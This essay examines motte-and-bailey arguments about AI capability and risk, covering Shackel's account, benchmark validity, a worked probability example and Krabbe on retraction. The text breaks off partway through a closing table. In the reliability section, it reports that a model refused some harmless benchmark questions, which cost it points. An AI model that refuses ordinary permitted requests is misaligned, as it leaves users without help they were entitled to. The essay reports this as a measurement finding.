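# Diagnosing motte-and-bailey claims about AI capability, safety and risk

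## Shackel's account: a bold claim advanced, a modest one defended

A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims that survives because its holders switch between bold claims and modest ones. They assert a bold claim and draw conclusions from it until somebody objects. Then they defend a modest claim that no sensible critic would deny, and say this was what they meant all along. Later they return to the bold claim without any new evidence for it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described the pattern under this name in 2005, in an attack on postmodernist writing about truth and knowledge. Bloggers adopted the name in 2014 for arguments about politics and religion, and one of them applied it to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI).

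People on every side of the AI debate now face this accusation, including companies that advertise what their systems can do or how safe they are, researchers who warn of catastrophe, and those who dismiss the warnings. Suppose a company announces that its AI system can replace a software engineer. When a customer asks for evidence, the company replies that it meant only that the system passes a well-known programming test. The next month, it again advertises a replacement for an engineer. The reply about the test was true, but customers are paying for an engineer, and the company has evidence only of a test result.

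Real statements seldom fit the motte-and-bailey pattern neatly, and the accusation is easy to make, so Shackel's exact meaning matters.

### The castle

Shackel tried out the idea in *Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres*, a paper for a conference at the University of Windsor in May 2003, and Randy Harris wrote a critical commentary on it. Shackel gave the full account in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), where he compared certain philosophical positions to a medieval castle.

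The castle's motte is a stone tower on a mound, "dark and dank", where nobody would choose to live. Its bailey is the pleasant land around the tower, enclosed by a ditch. The defenders can beat off a few attackers at the ditch, but they withdraw to the tower when a large force comes. Once the attackers give up, the defenders return to the bailey. In Shackel's comparison, the bailey is the bold claim, which its holders want but can defend only lightly, and the motte is the modest claim, which they can defend against almost anyone but do not much want.

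In Shackel's image, the tower exists only to let the owner keep the land, and the ditch does hold against a weak attack. Shackel thought that postmodernists had a ring of such light defences. A critic who objected to their use of "knowledge" would get an argument about "truth" in reply, and only a detailed attack would drive them back to the tower. So a person who defends a bold claim badly has not yet retreated from it. They retreat when they stop defending it and defend the modest claim instead.

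A doctrine in this sense can be a single belief or a whole theory with a dull but defensible core surrounded by exciting but fragile claims. Shackel called the diagnosis "invariably fatal", because anyone who knows the doctrine can then see that it depended on moving between the two. This is a strong claim, and the paper is openly a polemic. Shackel presented it as a small collection of rhetorical tricks, named to add to "a vocabulary of dismissal", and admitted to having no time to defend the charge against postmodernism as a whole. The case rests on worked examples, the fullest of which concerns the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

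### Foucault's "truth"

In "Truth and Power", the text Shackel examined, Foucault made a series of striking remarks about truth and politics. He also defined "truth" as "a system of ordered procedures" for producing, regulating, distributing, circulating and operating statements. Shackel tested the remarks by replacing each use of "truth" with this definition. The table does the same with a shortened form of the definition.

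| Foucault's wording | With the definition written in |
| --- | --- |
| "Truth is centred on the form of scientific discourse" | The procedures for producing statements centre on the form of scientific discourse |
| "truth is already power" | The procedures for producing statements are already power |
| The intellectual should seek "a new politics of truth" | The intellectual should seek a new politics of the procedures for producing statements |
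| The political question "is truth itself" | The political question is the procedures for producing statements |

The left-hand column seems to present a discovery about truth, namely that it is a kind of power and that no fact stands outside politics. The right-hand column contains remarks about institutions. Societies have procedures for deciding which statements to produce and circulate, science has a central place in them, and economic and political interests put pressure on them. Few people would dispute these remarks. Shackel complains that they also don't help answer the natural next question, which is why some institutions are better than others at arriving at the truth.

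A defender of Foucault can answer that he was proposing a theory of truth, not redefining a word. On this theory, to be true is just to be produced by such procedures. Shackel took the answer seriously and tried to show that the theory is false. His argument borrows the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that any theory of truth must allow that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. The argument then runs as follows.

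1. On the proposed theory, a sentence is true if and only if society manufactures the belief that it expresses.
2. By Tarski's condition, "the sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth.
3. Two thousand years ago, society did manufacture the belief that the sun revolves around the earth.
4. By steps 1 and 3, the sentence was true two thousand years ago.
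5. By steps 2 and 4, the sun revolved around the earth two thousand years ago.

Step 5 is absurd and steps 2 and 3 look secure, so we have to reject the theory in step 1. A defender of the theory could instead reject Tarski's condition as biased, because Tarski said he wanted to capture the classical idea of truth as correspondence with reality, as opposed to truth as usefulness. Shackel replied that the condition only describes how people apply the word "true", whatever property truth turns out to be, and that even very thin theories of truth satisfy it. This seems right, because a writer who rejects the condition is no longer talking about what everyone else calls truth, and so has gone back to redefining the word. Foucault's remarks are exciting but false if "truth" has its ordinary meaning, and true but dull if he has redefined it.

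The example is weaker as evidence that Foucault actually retreated. It establishes two readings, but Shackel wrote only that Foucault "can retreat" when pressed, and quoted no exchange in which a critic pressed him and got the dull reading in reply. Foucault also gave his definition openly, within a page or so of the striking remarks, and in one passage he warned readers that by "truth" he did not mean the body of truths waiting to be discovered. Shackel put that passage down to "poor craftsmanship", a slip that reveals the trick, but a more charitable reader would see Foucault explaining how he uses the word.

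In a 2014 post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Shackel answered defenders who made this point. He argued that if Foucault was never talking about truth, it made no sense for him to use the word. In Shackel's view, Foucault wanted readers to think he was offering a radical theory of truth, and he and his followers went back to that theory once the scrutiny eased. The best evidence for this is in Shackel's earlier paper, where he numbered fourteen places in one paragraph of Foucault's where the idea of truth appears and sorted them by sense. Eight carry the redefined sense, three the ordinary sense, and three both at once. That looks more like mixing the senses than like a consistent technical usage. Still, the sorting is one hostile reader's judgement, and it bears on how Foucault wrote, not on how he or his followers answered critics.

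### Truisms, redefinitions and doctrines

Shackel kept apart several things that later users of the idea tend to run together.

The simplest is the Troll's truism, a single ambiguous sentence "by which an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". Shackel's later example is "morality is socially constructed". A listener hears that nothing is right or wrong apart from what a culture decides. Under questioning, the speaker explains that "morality" meant people's beliefs about right and wrong, which of course they pick up largely from other people. One sentence does for both claims, and the speaker never has to change a word. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such sentences "deepities".)

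A book's title can also make a bolder claim than its text defends. Shackel pointed to *The Social Construction of Reality*, in which Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann remark early on that they mean the construction of belief.

Shackel's favourite case comes from the Sokal affair. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody of postmodernist writing, which denied, among other things, that there is a world with properties independent of human beings. The literary scholar Stanley Fish responded that "of course the world is real and independent of our observations", and that sociologists of science hold only that people construct the vocabularies in which they describe it. Shackel called this a beautiful example of the retreat. But the bold claim Fish was supposedly retreating from was written by Sokal, as parody. The charge would require evidence that Fish, or the sociologists he was defending,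 had asserted that claim in earnest.

Arbitrary redefinition is cruder than a Troll's truism, which exploits an ambiguity that ordinary speakers might already stumble over. In arbitrary redefinition, the author creates the second meaning by declaring it. Shackel called this Humpty Dumptying, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument". Examples include Foucault's use of "truth" and the sociologist David Bloor's use of "knowledge". Bloor defined knowledge as whatever people take to be knowledge, meaning beliefs that they hold with confidence, live by and endorse collectively. On that definition, asking whether an institution's endorsed beliefs are knowledge is only asking whether people endorse them.

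Shackel thought a writer has to prepare the audience for the switch, because normally nobody would fall for one so obvious. The writer uses the word in the new sense before defining it, then presents the definition as the deeper meaning of the old word, and follows with passages that invite both readings at once.

The motte-and-bailey doctrine is the wider category, since it may use truisms or redefinitions but requires neither. In the invented case above, the company said that its system could replace an engineer, then defended a different claim, that the system passes a test. No word changed its meaning between the two statements.

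Shackel made essentially this correction in the 2014 post. By then people were calling the pattern a fallacy or a form of strategic equivocation. Shackel rejected both descriptions but accepted some of the blame for the confusion. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and equivocation is a shift in the meaning of a term that should keep one meaning throughout. A doctrine is a set of propositions rather than an argument, so it cannot be a fallacy, and people can move between its parts without equivocating.

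Fallacies arise when somebody uses the doctrine. The crudest has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". The speaker gives good reasons for the modest claim and treats them as reasons for the bold one. If the company's salesman argued that the system can replace an engineer because it passed the programming test, that would be a fallacy, and a critic could point to the exact step where it goes wrong. A critic needs only one argument, with a premise and a conclusion, to charge someone with a fallacy, but needs a pattern across several statements to charge someone with holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine. Shackel allowed that these statements may come from different people who share the doctrine.

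### Alexander's version and the singularity

The idea owes its popularity to Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander had been criticising the way some social-justice activists argued when a reader told him that a philosophy paper already had a name for the tactic. Pollack (2014), in *Motte And Bailey*, reproduced that part of Alexander's essay in August 2014, and by September Shackel was remarking on a "flurry of use". In November Alexander wrote a cleaner account, *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, which leaves out most of the philosophy. In that account, you make a bold, controversial statement, retreat to an obvious one when challenged and say that you meant it all along, then go back to the bold one when the argument is over.

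Alexander's version is easier to apply than Shackel's and slightly different. He described an episode with a beginning and an end, in which one speaker makes every move. He also called it a fallacy, two months after Shackel had asked people not to. Most people who now make the accusation have Alexander's version in mind, so it is fair to ask them to identify the statement, the challenge, the retreat and the return.

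Alexander's examples range from religion to quack medicine, where a healer who promises to cure cancer retreats, when challenged, to saying that people need hope. Two examples criticize circles close to the blog. In one, critics of the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, say it promotes contested ideas such as utilitarianism as "rationality" and then defines rationality as whatever helps you achieve your goals. The other is an early application of the concept to AI forecasts.

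Alexander's example concerns people who predicted with certainty that a "singularity" was coming. Asked to justify the certainty, they defined the word as "a time when technology is so different that it is impossible to imagine". Hardly anyone would deny that technology will become very strange eventually. Everywhere else, Alexander wrote, they used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The strangeness of future technology is no evidence for that scenario. A forecaster would need evidence about how much of AI research machines can take over and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

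The singularity case combines all the parts of Shackel's account. The word is ambiguous in the way a Troll's truism is, and the inference is almost exactly "Motte, therefore Bailey". But Alexander named no forecaster and quoted no prediction, so the example is weak evidence that anyone in particular argued this way. Writers can avoid the problem by naming the scenario they mean. For example, the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a September 2026 working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a partner institute titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The title names a specific scenario and its supposed cause, and puts it as a question.

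### The mirror image

Alexander also noticed that the pattern has an opposite, an observation he credited to a friend, probably Robby Bensinger. He had written about this opposite that May in *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014). A straw man is a terrible argument that nobody holds, which a critic makes up in order to defeat it. A weak man is a terrible argument that a few unrepresentative people do hold, which the critic attacks as if it were the whole view. Alexander's example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation notorious for picketing funerals. Its members do behave this way, but their behaviour is almost no evidence about most believers.

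A critic who attacks a weak man replaces a strong position with one that is easier to attack, while the holder of a motte-and-bailey doctrine replaces a weak position with one that is easier to defend. From outside, the two can be hard to tell apart. In Alexander's illustration, one person defends feminism by saying that women are people, and another attacks it by saying that not all men are terrible. The defender can complain that the critic has picked the silliest thing any feminist ever said, and the critic can complain that the defender has picked the safest. Both complaints have some merit, and neither person has said which version of feminism they are arguing about.

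Alexander also noted that people harmed by an unrepresentative minority are entitled to complain about it, even though the complaint will unfairly damage everyone else under the same label. So quoting an extreme statement is not unfair in itself, but it becomes a weak man when the critic treats it as the view of people who never held it.

Alexander's remedy was to drop the disputed label and argue about a specific proposition, such as whether a treatment cures cancer, rather than whether quackery is acceptable. He thought that if it is even remotely difficult to work out who is playing which trick, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is good advice for two people who can still choose their words. It helps less with a public statement that a company or campaigner made months ago and that buyers, voters or regulators have since relied on, because somebody then has to establish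 what the statement claimed.

### What a diagnosis has to answer

A reader needs four terms to follow claims about AI. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, which gets its abilities from large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers write. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, or the resulting match. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards, such as the one Anthropic issued for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

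Qualifiers matter in such documents. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI's biochemical misuse capabilities "have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks". Without "on some benchmarks", a result about tests would become a claim about everything such experts can do.

Showing that a statement about AI belongs to a motte-and-bailey doctrine requires answering three questions, which are easier to take in order.

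1. What are the two readings? The critic should write out the bold claim and the modest claim in full, so that a reader can see what evidence each would need. If the words support only one of them, the inquiry stops here.
2. What does the record show? Two readings prove only that a statement is ambiguous. The critic also needs a challenge, a retreat to the modest claim and a later return to the bold one, with dates and wording, which is what Shackel's treatment of Foucault lacks.
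3. Whose claim is it? The person or organisation that defended the modest claim must also have asserted the bold one, or must answer in some way for those who did. Otherwise the critic may have joined one person's boast to another person's caution.

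## Writing out the strong and weak readings of an AI claim

Suppose a developer announces that its AI system "reads at a superhuman level". A critic can write out the two readings in four steps.

1. Copy the exact words, with the sentences around them, the date and the place of publication. A paraphrase often settles the ambiguity before anyone has looked at it.
2. Write the boldest reading that a reasonable member of the audience would take from the words.
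3. Write the most modest reading that the speaker could defend without giving the words a private meaning.
4. Beside each reading, write down what would make it false.

The strong reading of "superhuman" is that the system understands any document better than a skilled human reader does. The weak reading is close to how researchers use the word. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), they call a performance "superhuman" when it beats average human accuracy on a benchmark's questions. If the system regularly misread contracts that competent lawyers understood, the strong reading would be false, but the weak one could still be true. Only an error in the benchmark scores would refute the weak reading.

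The fourth step, identifying which observations would refute each reading, is the most useful. If the same observations would refute both readings, there is only one claim. If nothing could refute the modest reading, it is a truism, and the audience learned nothing from it.

The third step needs care because some people can defend a claim better than others. The blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) argues against Shackel that one person may be able to defend a position when another can defend only its obvious basics. So the critic should ask what the evidence supported when the speaker made the claim, and ignore how well a spokesperson answered questions. The post also observes that philosophical positions normally have a firm core surrounded by guesses, so many honest positions will have two readings.

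### Where AI claims stretch

The two readings usually differ in some identifiable respect, and a few of these recur in claims about AI.

The strong and weak readings of a claim can differ in the population they cover. A software company reports that "developers ship twice as much with AI". Its data may come from a single team that volunteered for the trial, while readers assume the claim covers developers everywhere. Results from other companies could refute the strong reading without affecting the weak one.

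The strong and weak readings can also differ in what they count. Suppose 1,000 customers write to a company, its AI system sends the first reply to 800 of them, and 500 of those 800 then have to ask for a person. The company can say that AI "handles 80% of enquiries", though it resolved only 30% of them. Readings of the common claim that AI writes 90% of code can differ in both ways, because the claim doesn't specify whose code it covers or what counts as writing it.

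Claims can also be ambiguous about how much people helped. "AI discovered a new drug" could describe a system that chose the disease target and designed the molecule, or one that ranked candidates chemists had already proposed. A critic can separate these readings by asking who chose the problem, who supplied hints, and who picked out the good answer. If a chemist found one useful molecule among a hundred AI suggestions, the result depended partly on the chemist's judgement.

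Running the AI system alone is the direct way to separate its contribution from the human one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does this for job tests in which candidates may use AI. Before any candidate sees a question, the testers simulate low-effort strategies, such as copying the question into the model and pasting back the answer, and record how often they pass. A candidate deserves little credit for a result that copying would have achieved. Similarly, running a drug-discovery system without the chemists would show how much credit it deserves for a drug.

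A claim can also blur "may" and "will". "AI could automate most office work within five years" can mean that nobody can rule this out, or that it will probably happen. Almost nothing could refute the first reading, because if five years passed without it happening, the speaker could still say it had been possible. Giving a probability helps, since 5% and 70% are different forecasts and call for different plans.

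Claims that dismiss AI risks can be ambiguous in a similar way. "There is no evidence that AI systems will seek power" may mean only that the speaker knows of no evidence, or it may mean that there is good reason to think AI systems won't. The weak reading supports the strong one more when people have looked harder for such evidence.

### Best attempt or every attempt

"The model can solve problems like this" might mean that it solved one once, that it usually does, or that it always does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how far apart these readings are. They assembled 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order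 or layout but call for the same skill.

The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. From these runs they estimated how often a single try succeeds and what happens over 16 tries at a family of questions, four on each. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | A single try is right | At least one of 16 tries is right | All 16 tries are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
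| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Each column is a correct answer to some version of "can the model do this?" A seller of the weakest model could truthfully advertise almost 99%, even though that model gets the right answer every time for fewer than one family in five.

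The gap between two models also depends on how tries are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every try counts. Part of the larger gap comes from Kelly and colleagues' choice to score refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some of these harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

The last column can't be calculated from the first. If each try failed independently, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% because its failures are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed. The second kind is probably worse for users, who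 can learn to avoid questions that always fail but get no warning of occasional failures.

Results can also depend on the model's reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 tries right for 67.6% of families when set to reason at length before answering, and for 35.3% at its low setting. For Gemini 4 Neon, the setting made almost no difference. A claim about what "the model" can do should therefore give the setting, particularly if customers will use a cheaper one.

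*Humanity's First Exam* also has a strong reading, that AI is less reliable than people at easy tasks, but the evidence supports only a weaker one. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of mostly older ones had got it wrong, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday questions. Four people each tried the original questions once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. The twelve best models all scored higher on a single try, though their scores include variants of the questions. The people did not answer each question 16 times, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

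Supporting a claim that a system works every time takes more trials than most demonstrations contain. If a system succeeds in all of *n* independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses this formula to limit how often a copier might pass, but it applies equally to failures. The limit is about 45% after five runs without a failure and 26% after ten. Getting it below 10% takes 29 such runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested.

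### From a test score to an ability

Most claims about AI abilities rest on benchmarks, and a benchmark's name usually suggests a broader ability than its questions can measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into parts that a critic can check separately. GSM8K, for example, is a mathematics benchmark meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The task is to answer word problems of the kind set in primary and middle school, and a response scores a point if it exactly matches the correct answer. Moving from the weak claim that a model answered most of these problems correctly to the strong claim that it can reason mathematically needs an argument.

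Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

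These percentages are rough because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers only papers published up to 2024. Still, it found that many benchmark papers did not supply the argument, which gives a critic good reason to ask for it when it is missing.

A sound test can mislead if its questions are a narrow sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is also narrower than its name suggests. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, so a buyer who needs help with customer service learns almost nothing from the score.

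Scores can also be inaccurate measures of the narrow skill itself. Kearns gives several reasons: the test questions may have been in the model's training data, companies may publish only their better results, and the answer key may contain mistakes. In some studies, just changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted the results. Kearns also points out that users want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children, and don't really care about its score on any particular benchmark.

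A speaker can support the bold claim by showing that the scores agree with other tests of the same ability and don't merely track something else. Pooling many benchmarks helps to show agreement, but the pooled result can still track something else. When Kearns applied the usual statistical method to results from a public leaderboard, the "ability" it extracted was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a method that accounts for size separately, and it was better at predicting scores on benchmarks it had not seen. That is useful evidence of an ability that extends beyond a single test, but it still comes from tests, and a claim about somebody's job needs evidence from the job.

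### How far evidence for the modest claim can go

A good test result is some evidence for the bold claim, even if it doesn't prove it. We can use basic probability theory to work out how strong that evidence is.

Let W be the weak claim that a system can solve well-specified programming problems, and let S be the strong claim that it can do a software engineer's whole job. S entails W, because any system that could do the whole job could also solve such problems. The evidence E is a high score on a programming benchmark.

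Now suppose that E bears on S only through W. Once we know that the system can solve well-specified problems, the score is no further evidence about the rest of the job, such as working out what a customer actually needs. In symbols, P(S|W and E) = P(S|W), where P(S|W) is the probability of S given W. The result follows in three steps.

1. Since S entails W, S is true exactly when S and W are both true. So P(S|E) = P(S and W|E).
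2. By the rules of conditional probability, P(S and W|E) = P(S|W and E) × P(W|E).
3. By the assumption about E, this equals P(S|W) × P(W|E).

Suppose we give W a probability of 0.6 and S a probability of 0.2 before seeing the score. A high score has a probability of 0.9 if W is true and 0.3 if W is false.

- The overall probability of a high score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66.
- After a high score, the probability of W is 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82.
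- P(S|W) is 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3.
- After a high score, the probability of S is 1/3 × 0.82, or about 0.27.

The weak reading, W, is fairly secure, but the strong reading, S, is probably false. More evidence of the same kind would do little to support S. A second, independent benchmark result of equal quality would raise the probability of W to 0.93 and that of S to 0.31. Even if such evidence made W certain, the probability of S could not exceed 1/3.

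The score raised the probability of the bold claim, S, from 0.20 to 0.27. But it also raised the probability that the modest claim is true and the bold one false, from 0.40 to 0.55. A customer who sees the score should therefore be more confident that the system solves programming problems but can't replace an engineer.

To get past the limit, the company needs evidence that distinguishes a system that can do the whole job from one that can only solve the benchmark problems. It could run a trial in which the system does an engineer's real work for several months. Suppose the trial would succeed with probability 0.8 if S is true and 0.2 if S is false. If the probability of S again starts at 0.2, a success would raise it to 0.5, which no number of benchmark results could do.

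A defender of the company can instead reject the assumption about E and argue that a system that can do the whole job is more likely to get a very high score on a very hard test. That may be true of some tests, but it is a claim about the test's construct validity, and the company would have to support it.

The derivation also requires that the bold claim entails the modest one. When a speaker has redefined a word, as Foucault did with "truth", the two claims may be about different things, so evidence for one may not support the other.

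### Harris's objection

All of this assumes that the critic has written the bold reading fairly. In *Commentary on Shackel* (2003), Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, objected that Shackel read his opponents uncharitably, and called him "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists.

Jamal (2023) quotes this passage in *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, a thread on a philosophy forum, and takes Harris to mean that the critic may be attacking a straw man. Like Alexander's weak man, a straw man is the mirror image of a motte-and-bailey. A straw man and a motte-and-bailey produce the same two readings, so the second and third steps of the procedure can't show which one occurred.

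The objection has some force against Shackel. His 2005 abstract refers to "dishonest devices", which is a charge about motives, and an ambiguous passage can't establish a motive. But if critics always had to accept the most defensible reading, they could never hold anyone to a bold claim. When the company advertised its system as a replacement for an engineer, for example, critics would have had to take it to mean only that the system passed a test.

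Harris relied on what philosophers call the principle of charity, and they disagree about how much it demands. According to *A New Approach to Charity*, many authors want the interpreter to make an argument as rational as possible. Philosophers often add that the interpreter must be faithful to what the person said. These demands conflict in the engineer case, where the sensible claim is about a test and the advertisement was about a job. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) separates maximal from sub-maximal principles of charity and treats them all as practical rules for interpreting arguments, rather than merely moral ones.

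*Charity for Moral Reasons?* (Stevens, 2021) defends a moral duty of charity that other considerations can outweigh and whose demands depend on the kind of conversation. This seems the most useful view for claims about AI. Two researchers trying to solve a problem together should help each other find the best version of a half-formed idea. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system has no duty to look for the best version of the advertisement's claims, and its patients could suffer if it did.

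The critic has to choose between the reading the speaker intended and the one the audience took, depending on the charge. An accusation of dishonesty concerns the intended reading, and here the speaker deserves the benefit of the doubt. If the complaint is that people relied on a claim without enough evidence, the audience's reading matters more, whatever the speaker had in mind. Under US advertising law, the audience's reading similarly matters when a claim is ambiguous.

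A critic needs evidence both for what the speaker meant and for what the audience understood. To find out what the speaker meant, the critic can look at what the speaker went on to conclude. If a company follows its claim by telling customers that they can now hire fewer engineers, only the bold reading supports that conclusion, and the company can't plausibly say that it was only talking about a test. To find out what the audience understood, the critic can ask some ordinary readers to put the claim in their own words. Critics shouldn't rely on their own interpretation for this, because they have a motive to choose the boldest one.

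Different audiences may also understand the same claim differently. Specialists who read "superhuman" may think of an average benchmark score, while a school choosing software may think it reads better than its teachers. The critic should then write out both readings and say which audience the charge concerns. It also helps to ask the speaker, before publishing the charge, which reading they meant.

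## Testing the record for a retreat and a return

Writing out the two readings shows that a statement could serve two purposes. To find out whether anybody used it that way, a critic puts the speaker's statements and the challenges to them in date order. A motte-and-bailey charge then has to pass five tests.

1. The speaker asserted the bold claim or knowingly conveyed it. The best source is the original text or recording, or an archived copy of a web page, because companies edit their pages.
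2. Somebody challenged the bold claim, and the speaker knew about it. A letter that the speaker answered or a question at a hearing is enough, but a critical post that the speaker may never have read is not.
3. The speaker's reply defended only the modest claim. The critic needs the whole reply, since a cautious sentence may come from an answer that went on to defend the bold claim too.
4. The speaker did not retract the bold claim. The critic has to look through corrections, later versions of the page and later interviews, and should list the places searched.
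5. The speaker used the bold claim again without new support. This takes a later dated statement, along with whatever evidence the speaker offered for it at the time.

The words "knowingly conveyed" are there because advertisers often suggest a bold claim without stating it, for example by showing a picture of an empty office or reposting a customer's excited praise. The critic then needs evidence that the company knew how people would take it. This could be a conclusion the company drew that only the bold reading supports, or earlier complaints from customers who had misunderstood.

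An old advertisement counts as a return to the bold claim if the company is still paying to show it months after answering the challenge, but not if the company forgot to take it down.

### What a speaker gives up by retracting

The fourth test depends on what counts as a retraction. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Erik Krabbe (1999) tried to work out when people in an argument may retract what they said. Somebody who never retracts, even against good arguments, "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant". But a discussion also breaks down if people drop a claim as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In one of Krabbe's examples, a speaker agrees that a witness is trustworthy, hears that this means accepting the witness's statement, and only then suggests that the witness may not be trustworthy.

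Krabbe, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, describes each speaker as having commitments, which the other side can use to build a case. A commitment can be an assertion, which the speaker has to defend if asked, or a mere concession, which the speaker doesn't have to defend. If a critic accepts, for the sake of argument, that a company's test was fair, the company can build on that point but can't demand that the critic prove it.

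In most kinds of discussion, speakers may retract an assertion without explaining why, but they have to accept the consequences, which depend on the role the assertion played.

- If it was the claim in dispute, the speaker has lost that part of the argument.
- If it was a reason for something else, the speaker also loses the argument it belonged to, including any reasons that worked only together with it and any offered in support of it.
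- If it was the conclusion of an argument whose premises the speaker had accepted, the speaker has to give up at least one of those premises as well.

Krabbe illustrates the loss of a reason with a conversation about skating. Peter says that the good skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac says so. When Olga asks what good the almanac is, Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to the weather reports instead. He can keep his forecast, but he has lost the whole argument from the almanac. If Olga goes on to question John's reliability, she is attacking an argument that Peter has already dropped, and Krabbe counts this as a kind of straw man. (In a note, Krabbe credits a comment by Chris Reed with an important limit on the rule. Reasons that support the conclusion independently survive.)

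Some commitments are harder to take back than others. Krabbe calls a shared assumption a presumption if anyone who wants to drop it has to give a reason. We could treat it as a presumption that words have their ordinary meaning. A company that says it meant "professional" in a special sense would then have to show that its readers could have known this.

Krabbe also discusses what happens after someone loses a point, which bears on the return. Two people who disagree about whether one of them is committed to a proposition can settle it in a stricter discussion of that point alone. If the person resisting the proposition loses, they have to concede it, and they can't drop it when the ordinary conversation resumes unless they give up one of the premises that led to it. Similarly, a company that has admitted under questioning that it has only a test result shouldn't go back to talking as if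 it had more, unless it corrects the admission or produces new evidence.

Krabbe's model covers a conversation between two people who both hear every move, but a public claim reaches many people who never see the correction. Customers who changed their plans because of an advertisement in March won't learn that the company quietly edited a sentence in April. A public retraction should therefore reach roughly the people who relied on the claim, and it should withdraw anything else that depended on the claim, such as an estimate of savings.

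### One exchange with four endings

Suppose that on 2 March a company advertises an AI system that "now translates as well as a professional". The advertisement includes a chart of scores on a test that uses news articles. On 10 March a law firm asks whether it can stop paying translators for its contracts, and what evidence supports the claim. The bold claim is that the system matches professionals at translation generally, including contracts. The modest claim is that it matched them on the news test.

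The table gives four ways in which the exchange could continue.

| | The company's reply on 14 March | Its advertisement in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification | We meant the news test on the chart. Keep your translators for contracts. | "Matches professionals on news articles" |
| Retraction | We claimed too much. We have no evidence about contracts and have withdrawn the advertisement. | "Matches professionals on news articles" |
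| Retreat with return | The system equalled professionals on a respected public test. | "Why are you still paying translators?" |
| Return with new evidence | The system equalled professionals on a respected public test. | "As good as a professional on contracts", with a link to a trial on 400 contracts |

The company that clarifies and the company that retracts behave identically in September, but they give different accounts of what they claimed in March, which the critic can check. The chart makes the clarification believable. But if the page also had a calculator showing how much a customer would save by dismissing its translators, the company conveyed the bold claim, and "we meant the news test" is untrue. It should then retract the claim instead of clarifying it and, by Krabbe's rules, also remove the calculator, because the savings depended on the claim.

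The replies in the last two rows are identical. On 14 March, nobody could have known which company would return to the bold claim without evidence and which would run a trial, so a critic who made the accusation that day would have been guessing. The trial doesn't prove the claim, since the company may have chosen easy contracts or lenient judges. But the argument is now about the trial, and the charge of retreating and returning no longer applies.

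The new evidence has to be relevant to the difference between the two claims. A second high score on news articles would not have been enough, just as more benchmark results could not show that a system can do an engineer's whole job.

### When only some of the tests are met

Many real cases will include only part of the sequence of retreat and return, often because nobody challenged the claim or the speaker never replied. The critic can still describe these cases accurately.

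| What the critic can show | Fair verdict |
| --- | --- |
| The speaker never made or conveyed the bold claim | Somebody else exaggerated, possibly the critic |
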